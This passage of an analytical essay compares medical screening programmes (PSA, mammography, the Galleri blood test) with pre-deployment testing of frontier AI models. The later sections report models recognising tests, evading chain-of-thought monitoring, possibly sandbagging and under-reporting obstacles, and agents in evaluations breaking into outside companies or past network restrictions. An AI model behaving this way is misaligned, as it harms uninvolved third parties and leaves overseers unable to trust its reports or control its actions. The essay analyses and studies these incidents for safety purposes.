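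Researchers can also study a disease's natural history without telling the parents of healthy children that their child may be at risk. With the parents' permission, they can store blood spots, test them years later and see which children with a suspicious result fell ill. Delaying the tests is acceptable only while there is no effective treatment to withhold. Before doctors offered early transplants, such a study could have shown that most infants with low enzyme activity stay well through early childhood, though not whether the transplants work.

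## Why screening persists when the evidence is weak

New York began screening newborns for Krabbe disease under pressure from parents and continued after the first results were poor. Other tests have also stayed in use, or spread, despite evidence that was weak or pointed to harm. One reason is that screening looks much better to the people who go through it than in a trial.

### The popularity paradox

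Suppose an overdiagnosed patient has surgery and is well ten years later. She will naturally think the test saved her life, and her doctor may agree, because neither can know what the tumour would have done if left alone. So the more overdiagnosis and overtreatment a programme causes, the more people believe it saved their lives. Raffle and Gray, whose textbook the first section quoted, call this the *popularity paradox*.

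The UK committee's estimates for PSA testing show how strong this effect can be. Of 1,000 men screened, 28 are diagnosed with cancer and up to 2 are saved. If all 28 believe the test saved them, at least 26 are wrong. This is true whether 20 of them are overdiagnosed, as the committee thinks, or only 4 or 5, as Brentnall's figures suggest, because the men who are neither overdiagnosed nor saved would have had the same outcome after a later diagnosis. A more sensitive test that found another 20 harmless tumours would save no more lives, but it could raise the number of grateful patients to 48.

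In *Prostate cancer screening rationed as David Cameron slams health bosses*, Quinn reports that Cameron, the former British prime minister, who had prostate cancer without symptoms, offers his successful treatment as an argument for screening. His tumour may well have been dangerous, but a man with a harmless one would have had the same experience and could sincerely make the same argument.

Other outcomes also tend to increase demand. A false alarm ends in relief, a missed cancer makes people want a better test, and the family of a man who died without being screened may believe a test would have saved him. A man left incontinent by an unnecessary operation usually can't know he didn't need it.

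Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues interviewed 500 American adults by telephone for *Enthusiasm for Cancer Screening in the United States* (2004). Most (87%) thought routine cancer screening was almost always a good idea. More than a third had had a false positive, and many of them remembered it as very frightening, but 98% of those who had one were glad they had taken the test. Two thirds of all respondents wanted to be tested for cancer even if nothing could be done about it.

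The interviews took place more than 20 years ago, before overdiagnosis got much public attention. They also don't show that the respondents were simply misinformed. Someone who wants to know about an untreatable cancer values the knowledge itself, which the net-benefit formula in the second section leaves out.

### When Congress overrules a panel

Politicians hear from grateful patients and bereaved families. In January 1997 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. Within weeks, the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a non-binding resolution in favour of mammograms at that age. In March the National Cancer Institute's advisory board voted 17 to 1 to recommend them every one or two years.

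Much the same happened in 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The health secretary told women to carry on as before. Congress was then writing the 2010 health reform, which required insurers to cover any preventive service that the Task Force grades highly. Congress added a clause excluding the November 2009 breast screening advice, so insurers had to follow the earlier advice and cover mammograms from age 40.

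The senators' preferred advice looks better today than it did in 1997. The final results of the UK Age trial give some support for starting at 40, and the Task Force lowered its starting age in 2024. But in 1997 that trial was years away from its first results on deaths, and specialists were deeply divided. The unanimous vote suggests that the senators were responding to something other than the trials. Voting for mammograms carried little political risk, since the women who would have false alarms or needless surgery didn't know who they were and so couldn't organise.

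### Lawsuits

In *Winners and Losers* (2004), the American family doctor Daniel Merenstein describes being sued by a 53-year-old patient who did not have a PSA test after the two discussed its benefits and risks. Another doctor later ordered the test without any discussion and found advanced cancer. The patient's lawyers argued that doctors in Virginia normally ordered the test without asking, so a doctor who followed national guidelines had fallen below the local standard of care. The jury cleared Merenstein but held his training programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein wrote that he now ordered more tests and saw patients as potential plaintiffs.

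The law exposes doctors to more risk for failing to test than for overdiagnosis, for the same reason that the popularity paradox arises. A patient whose doctor didn't test can point to a tumour that a test might have found, whereas an overdiagnosed patient can hardly prove that he never needed an operation. He can sue only if the operation was botched.

It's less clear how much testing the fear of being sued causes. Some of the physicians in Ganguli and colleagues' survey gave it as a reason for further tests, but doctors may overstate this motive. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American soldiers, who can't sue for malpractice when they are treated in military hospitals. They found that this lowered spending on the soldiers' hospital stays by about 5%. But Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*,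 found no fall in the use of advanced scans in three states that had made it much harder to sue emergency doctors. Neither study looked at screening. Together, they suggest that the legal threat adds somewhat to testing but isn't the main reason for it, and that doctors' habits may outlast a change in the law.

### Selling Galleri

Grail began selling its multi-cancer blood test in the United States in 2021, years before it had results from a randomised trial. A regulatory exception let it do so without Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, according to Boston 25 News' *FDA panel endorses blood cancer test from Grail* (2026). The list price is $949, and most buyers pay it themselves. By February 2026, the company had sold nearly 500,000 tests, more than 185,000 of them in the previous year, Newsmax reports.

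Grail's share price fell by about half when it announced that the NHS-Galleri trial had missed its main endpoint, but sales kept growing. GRAIL (2026) reports sales of more than 174,000 tests in the first nine months of 2026, up 36% on the same period of 2025. Growth in test sales slowed to 24% in the third quarter, when revenue rose by only 14% and the company was offering promotional prices, so demand may be weakening.

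Investors probably cared more about whether insurers would ever pay for the test. Grail lost $103.6 million on revenue of $37.5 million in the third quarter. At that rate, it can hardly become profitable by selling only to people who pay for the test themselves.

On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed a law that allows Medicare, the largest insurer, to cover multi-cancer tests. Medicare is a public programme that mainly serves Americans aged 65 and over. The law is named after Nancy Gardner Sewell, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2021. Her daughter Terri, a Democratic congresswoman, sponsored it. According to her office's *On World Cancer Day, Rep. Sewell Celebrates Signing* (2026), 339 representatives and 68 senators backed the bill, more than any other in that Congress. Grail had lobbied for versions of it since 2020, the year before the company's test went on sale, according to ProPublica's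 *Lobbying by GRAIL, LLC*.

The law doesn't guarantee payment. Medicare can cover only tests that the FDA has approved and that have shown clinical benefit, and officials can still set conditions. Boston 25 News gives 2028 as the start of coverage, while a factsheet from the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2026), which supported the bill, gives January 2029 and an initial upper age limit of 65 that rises by one year annually. With that limit, few Medicare patients would qualify at first.

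Sewell's office says that without the law, Medicare might have taken more than a decade after FDA approval to cover the tests. That would be a long wait if the tests work. But researchers will not compare cancer deaths in the NHS-Galleri trial until around 2030, six years after the final visits, so Medicare could begin paying before anyone knows whether screening reduced deaths.

When the FDA's advisers discussed Galleri, GRAIL's cancer blood test, in September 2026, patients told them that the test had saved their lives, according to WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026). GRAIL says that more than 200 doctors, patients and others supported approval in writing or in person. Philip Castle, who directs cancer prevention at the National Cancer Institute, warned that a broad rollout would risk harm and waste resources. The advisers still voted that the benefits outweighed the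 risks, although they objected to the phrase "early detection" in the test's marketing. AP's *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* quotes one adviser, Victor van Berkel, calling his vote "a hopeful rather than an accurate one".

Hope is understandable because most cancer deaths come from cancers that have no screening test. Tom Beer, an oncologist who makes this point, is chief medical officer of Abbott's cancer diagnostics business, and Abbott is seeking approval for a rival test. The lack of other tests makes a good one more valuable, but it isn't evidence that this one prevents deaths.

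### The British prostate campaign

Britain has no comparable industry selling PSA tests to the public, so its campaign for prostate screening relied more on charities, politicians and patients. After the UK National Screening Committee published its draft recommendation in November 2025, Cameron warned that it would lead to deaths. The final recommendation, in May 2026, covered even fewer men. Cameron urged the health secretary to reject it, and Prostate Cancer Research accused the committee of "condemning thousands to preventable deaths".

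Mike Richards, the committee's chairman, replied that he understood the public and political support for wider screening but that programmes must do more good than harm. He also said that PSA screening doesn't improve overall survival, which is a weak argument because the trials were far too small to show whether it does.

In June the government accepted the recommendation to screen men with a BRCA2 variant and a relevant family history, starting in 2027. It also promised money for more Black men to join the TRANSFORM trial, and £2.8 million for wider access to treatments that target only the tumour. Clarke's *All black men aged 45-74 to be offered screening for prostate cancer* puts the trial funding at £20 million. The headline overstates the promise, because Black men in that age group would be invited to join the trial's second stage, and only if the first stage succeeds.

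David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, praised the decision. By November he had left the government and become an ambassador for Prostate Cancer Research. In *Prostate cancer has devastated my family*, Lammy puts the trial funding at up to £18 million and says wider recruitment of Black men is unlikely to begin before 2028. He expects only about 1,500 men in England to qualify for the BRCA2 programme.

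Pressure grew again in October. On the 26th, MPs spent 90 minutes debating a petition that more than 100,000 people had signed. Mansfield (2026), in *MP demands prostate cancer screening after constituent diagnosed with terminal illness*, reports that David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat, described a constituent who learned at 56 that his cancer was terminal. The case shows how terrible the disease can be, but we can't tell from it whether a PSA test would have found the man's tumour in time, or how many other men would have had needless treatment.

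Five days earlier, the Welsh parliament had also debated prostate cancer. Groves reports in *Senedd backs calls for inclusion of prostate cancer in national strategy* that Paul Davies, a Conservative member who has the disease, proposed a national screening programme and cited survival rates close to 100% after early detection. Such figures persuade people, although survival after diagnosis is poor evidence for screening, as the first section explained, and ministers use them too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026) compares survival at stage 1 and stage 4 to explain why early diagnosis matters.

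### What the advocates get right

Campaigners have sometimes been right while official bodies were slow to act. Patients with PKU got a treatment partly because one mother would not accept that nothing could be done. By 1996 randomised trials had shown that stool tests prevent deaths from bowel cancer, but England didn't begin its national programme until 2006. Lammy cites an estimate by the epidemiologist Peter Sasieni and the bioethicist Stephen John that starting a decade sooner could have prevented 20,000 premature deaths. This is a strong argument for acting quickly once good evidence exists, but it doesn't justify acting before then.

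Some of Lammy's complaints about the prostate decision are also fair. He says the committee has refused to let independent experts test its model, although the decision depends heavily on it. He also points out that the agency that assesses drugs for the NHS may now accept a higher price per year of healthy life, while the screening committee's limit has stayed the same. The health service could therefore pay more to treat incurable prostate cancer than to find it early. That is hard to defend if screening does more good than harm and costs only slightly too much, but raising the limit makes no difference if screening does net harm.

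The charge of paternalism is less convincing. Sasieni and John object that the committee weighed longer life against side effects without evidence that men share its values. But someone also has to weigh the two before a programme invites every man, and without a programme individuals can still ask for a test. Lammy wants ministers to confirm this right in writing, which seems reasonable. He adds that PSA testing is 25% lower in the most deprived areas, where men are more likely to learn of their cancer after it has spread. Testing on request may therefore leave some poorer men with late diagnoses, and it probably overdiagnoses more of the richer ones, as thyroid scans did in South Korea.

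Sceptics of screening also have interests. A government or insurer that refuses to screen saves money immediately, while any resulting deaths come years later and are not traced to anyone's decision. Researchers who have spent decades criticising a test have reputations to protect, as do those who ran the favourable trials. In the mammography dispute, Miller had led the Canadian trial and some of Duffy's colleagues the Swedish one, so each side was defending its own work. A conclusion that benefits the people who reach it deserves careful checking, but whether it is true has to be judged from the trial data.

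### How programmes come to an end

A programme is easiest to stop when it was set up as a study. Quebec and Germany tested infants for neuroblastoma for a limited time, so continuing would have required a new decision, and the results didn't justify one. Japan had to halt an established national service. This may have been easier because the disease was rare, so few families believed the test had saved their child, and because the programme was public, so the ministry didn't have to persuade a company to give up its sales. One case can't show which of these explanations mattered most.

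Health services more often narrow a programme than close it. England stopped inviting women under 25 to cervical screening in 2003, partly because treating harmless lesions can affect later pregnancies. When the television personality Jade Goody died of cervical cancer at 27 in 2009, campaigners demanded that the age be lowered again. The government asked its expert advisers to review the evidence, and they unanimously kept it at 25. In 2022 Wales lengthened the interval between tests from three years to five for younger women with a negative HPV result. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition against the change, but the health service kept the longer interval. It could explain that women would lose little protection because the HPV test misses fewer lesions than the smear.

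Galleri would be harder to withdraw. In the PATHFINDER 2 study, the test correctly found cancer in about 0.5% of participants. At that rate, the 174,000 tests sold in nine months would have found more than 800 cancers, and most of those patients have reason to feel grateful whether or not the test helped them. Grail expects the FDA's decision by early 2027. If the trial later shows no fall in deaths, Medicare may already be paying for the test, and officials would have to take the test away from people who believe it saves lives.

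## What tests of frontier AI detect, what they miss and what harm they have done

Like Grail's cancer test, testing of frontier AI models came into wide use before anyone could measure how much harm it prevents. These models answer questions, write software and, as *agents*, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. An attacker could use the same abilities. Pre-deployment testing is meant to show how dangerous those abilities are before the public can use the model.

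### Who tests, and what counts as a positive

The company that builds a model usually tests it first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It tests for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research so much that people lose control of the results. It tracks only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists commitments that many of them share, such as drawing out a model's full abilities during tests and halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

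OpenAI defines two levels of danger for each ability, High and, above it, Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that in cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Models at both levels need safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified those safeguards.

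The procedure resembles a screening programme:

| Screening | Testing a frontier AI model |
|---|---|
| Condition | An ability that could enable severe harm |
| Test | Automated tasks that stand in for the real activity |
| Cut-off | A score that the company chooses in advance |
| Work-up | Attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, tests by outsiders |
| Treatment | Refusals, monitoring, restricted access or a delayed release |
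| Outcome | Attacks and deaths prevented |

A group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders often test the model too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released in September, lists evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

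OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", which are machine-learning terms for positive predictive value and sensitivity. To calculate either, it would need to know which models have the dangerous ability. Cancer screening programmes can use biopsies and later diagnoses to find out who had cancer, but AI testers often have nothing comparable. They also can't easily count the last item in the table, because an attack that never happens leaves no record.

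In medical screening, the person screened bears most of the harm and gets most of the benefit. A company that tests its own model pays for the test and loses sales if it delays the release, but most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise have been attacked.

### Why a negative result is weak evidence

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can show what a model is able to do but not the most it could do. A model that fails a task may still succeed with further training, better instructions or better software around it. In one set of tests, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. OpenAI accepts the point and treats its own test results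 as a lower bound on what its models can do.

Testers assessing misuse by people only need to get more out of a model than an attacker would, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. They don't need to find its true limit. A company has some advantages over attackers because it can test a version that almost never refuses and can train it further. A negative result is therefore fairly reassuring about amateurs, less so about a government's hackers, and least of all about a model that acts on its own and might use abilities no tester brought out. The company loses its advantages if someone steals the model.

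Companies hope that milder abilities will appear well before dangerous ones and give them time to prepare. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late such a warning may come. They place all dangers on one scale and let r(u) be the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. They call this rate "test sensitivity", although it isn't the share of cases detected, as in medicine. The testers report the highest level they detect. If the threshold is at y\* and the AI model has reached a higher level y, the chance that they notice is

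1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

If r is a constant k, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−k(y − y\*)). Suppose one unit on the scale is the progress from one model generation to the next.

| Generations past the threshold | Chance of noticing (k = 1) | Chance of noticing (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

With k = 1, testers would underestimate the danger by about one generation on average, and with k = 2, by about half a generation. These values are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues admit that the real rates are hard to estimate. They also leave out false alarms by assuming that a test never detects a danger that isn't there.

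### Tests that models outgrow

A test also stops being informative when every new model passes it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so METR could not tell exactly how capable it was.

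Similarly, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also solved the test in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The success rate rose from zero to about 100% between two generations, which left little time for a warning.

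The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for intruders. AISI had also tested versions of the models without their safeguards against cyberattacks. But AISI thinks the results are more likely to understate the models' abilities than overstate them, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones. The test doesn't show whether the model could stay hidden from a good security team, which many organisations lack.

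Twelve successes in 12 attempts leave little doubt about the ability, but 12 failures would have been much less informative. If a model had a 5% chance of breaking into such a network on each independent attempt, it would fail all 12 attempts in 54% of such tests. Someone who ran it 60 times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 60 runs at that price would cost about $10,000, which a criminal group could easily afford.

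### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tumour, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported evidence that models misbehave less often when they recognise that they are in a test.

The problem seems to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Companies rely on that reasoning to notice when something is wrong.

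Models may also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra little better than GPT-6 Astra at biological tasks. Two outside evaluators got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is possible, but sandbagging isn't needed to explain the differences, because evaluators who use different tasks often get different results. The model also didn't hold back in AISI's simulated network.

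OpenAI's framework proposes better ways to draw out a model's abilities or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper estimate of them. Testers can also train a model to show what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of good performance. Nobody can supply such examples for an attack that no human has thought of.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested does more damage to tests of how it behaves. A tester can put a model in a situation where it could apparently do harm unobserved. The tester learns something important if the model does harm, but if it behaves well, it may be trustworthy or it may have recognised the test.

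### False alarms and precautions

AI companies often act on suspicion because their tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having High capability in biology, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical capability in cybersecurity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence at that point as preliminary. More tests supported the precaution within four weeks. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, though this was the company's own assessment.

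Pauker and Kassirer's formula from the second section shows why such precautions can be sensible. If safeguards on a dangerous model do 99 times as much good as needless safeguards do harm, a company should add them whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. When the possible harm is that severe, a company has good enough reason to act if it cannot rule out the danger.

Needless safeguards can still block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and they use up computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computation. If a company would add the same safeguards whatever the result, the test no longer affects that decision. This corresponds to Pauker and Kassirer's upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing.

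A correct positive test result can also be the equivalent of overdiagnosis, if the model has a dangerous ability that nobody would ever have used to cause severe harm. The company can't identify such cases afterwards, because once it has added safeguards, it can't tell what would have happened without them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most biological tests of AI models are written questions, on which the best models outperform experts. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a beginner using the model can do more in a real laboratory, just as finding more early tumours doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether models help beginners with laboratory work.

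Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

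| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Rate that experts and forecasters had predicted | 12% | 27% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no visible difference. With only nine successes, though, the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

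Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

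The participants' habits help explain why good scores on written questions didn't carry over to laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. For one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, an error that beginners can't easily spot. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task, so lack of use doesn't fully explain the result.

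The result suggests that the models of summer 2025 didn't transform what beginners could do, so OpenAI's precaution that July, which concerned help for novices, may have been a false alarm. We can't conclude this with any confidence, because the result's intervals include a doubling of success.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and a determined attacker could practise for longer. But an attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided. The trial also measured the completion of laboratory tasks, which is still some way from carrying out an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but funders had no authority over its design.

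The biggest limitation is the age of the models. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Both companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

### When the test does the damage

To find out whether a model can attack computer systems, testers have to let it try, often with its safeguards switched off. In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

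OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, and harmful software from one of them ran on 15 systems. Unlike patients, who can refuse a colonoscopy, the people harmed by these break-ins had no part in the tests and had not agreed to the risk.

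A hacking test becomes more dangerous as the model gets better at hacking, whereas an ordinary screening test is about as dangerous for a healthy patient as for an ill one. The models that most need testing are therefore also the riskiest to test. In the net-benefit formula, the burden of the hacking test (c) would rise with the probability of danger (p) instead of staying fixed.

Both companies changed their practices. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools, and has its strongest models continually try to break out of their isolation so that staff can find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier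 AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it.

The August changes weren't enough. On 20 September a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number doesn't show how many of the alleged incidents happened during tests.

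The September incident also shows that a capable model can break out during training, so giving up testing wouldn't remove the risk. The break-ins were better evidence of what the agents would do than a simulation could have been, and they led to stricter rules. But they harmed Hugging Face and the other victims, and better isolation might have provided much of the same information without harming anyone.

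### What followed the positive results

Developers usually respond to a positive result by restricting the model, not by cancelling its release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring it Critical in cybersecurity. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also classes as Critical, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections built for Astra. The public versions of such models have safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and OpenAI gives only separately approved users access to a version that refuses less.

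The exception was GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release in late September after internal tests found problems with safety and with how the model handled tasks without authorisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. So OpenAI held this model back because of how it behaved, after releasing GPT-6 Astra despite its dangerous abilities.

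On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI says the new model performs about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra. It is also OpenAI's first public release that the company classes as High for speeding up AI research.

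No one can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody outside the company ever used GPT-6.1 Astra. The costs are also uncertain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that pausing training and evaluation in September came at "a real competitive cost", but a company has an interest in stressing what it gives up by being cautious. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the early training of new models by six weeks but says no incident prompted this. Anthropic's delay is therefore not clearly an example of a company acting on a test result.

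Outsiders may soon be able to judge such decisions better. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them access to some of the models, code, training data and monitoring systems that its own researchers use. ITPro reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and that Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Evaluators can learn much more from this access than from a finished model, although OpenAI still decides what to do with their findings.

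OpenAI also wants companies to agree on common thresholds beyond which they must prove that their safeguards are adequate. It suggests basing these partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity is much further removed from actual harm than a hacking test or a laboratory trial. A model could stay below the agreed limit and still become more dangerous because someone gave it better tools, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

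## Which conditions for worthwhile screening hold for frontier AI

Nobody has run a trial of whether testing AI models before release prevents attacks. When screening committees lack trial evidence, they rely more on criteria such as Wilson and Jungner's ten principles from 1968 and the ten that Andermann and colleagues compiled in 2008. The same criteria can show where the case for testing AI models is strong or weak.

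Several authors have already compared AI with medicine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws on early drug trials, in which the absence of side effects in a few patients counted as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide led to stricter rules. *Model Medicine* (2026) proposes ways to diagnose and treat faults in AI models. *Position* (2026), on AI in health care, cites the breast, prostate and lung trials to argue that screening is counterproductive when it finds problems but gives doctors no real opportunity to improve the outcome.

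The table gives a verdict on each criterion.

| | 1968 principles | 2008 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Important problem | Recognised need; defined objectives |
| Partly met | Early stage; suitable test; acceptable test; accepted treatment; facilities; agreement on whom to treat; reasonable cost; continuity | Target population; integrated programme; quality assurance; equity; planned evaluation |
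| Not met | Natural history | Evidence of effectiveness; informed choice |
| Unknown | – | Benefits outweigh harm |

The verdicts are judgements, and counting them would be misleading because one unmet condition can be enough to make screening fail. Infant neuroblastoma screening seemed to meet almost every principle except the one requiring that the disease's natural history be understood, yet it did not measurably reduce deaths.

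### How often a dangerous ability leads to harm

The problem is important, since a biological attack could kill thousands of people and AI agents have already broken into real companies. Developers have also defined which harms they want to prevent. But AI testing fails the natural history condition, which requires understanding how often a dangerous ability leads to harm if nobody intervenes.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI with nuclear power, where engineers trace possible accidents back to their causes and forward to their consequences. Researchers have begun to do something similar for AI, including nine kinds of cyberattack. They divide an attack into steps, estimate how it would go without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much a model would help. For rare disasters, they have few or no past cases to check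 their estimates against, so they may have to rely on experts' guesses.

How much an AI model's ability helps an attacker depends on the other steps in the attack. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, he will succeed about 3% of the time. If a model makes one step certain, his chance rises to about 6%, and if it makes three steps certain, to about 25%. A test of one step can't distinguish between these cases. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, therefore recommends asking what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has.

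A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives a biological example. If a model can't troubleshoot laboratory protocols, it probably won't help a terrorist much. But even if it can, a beginner may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow the answer. The trial with 153 novices suggests that this is a real obstacle.

The evidence is better for cyberattacks, because the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents capable of an attack will sometimes carry one out against a real target. But a few incidents can't show how often that happens or how much damage criminals would do with the same models.

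Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could supply some of the missing evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that these models largely lack the safeguards a company can apply when it runs a model for its customers. Researchers who tracked crimes committed with open-weight models would come closer to observing an untreated disease. But they might not be able to tell which model a criminal had used, and the results might not apply to more capable models.

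The principle of a recognisable early stage holds slightly better, although Barnett and Thiergart point out that the milder abilities developers watch for may appear together with the dangerous ones if the same improvement causes both. The danger can also begin before release. The model that got past its network restrictions in September was still in training. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains that pre-release tests suit products such as cars, whose main risk is to the customer.

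### What a clean result can rule out

Kaur calculates how much a developer learns when a model gives no harmful answer to any of 520 test requests, the number in one widely used set.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
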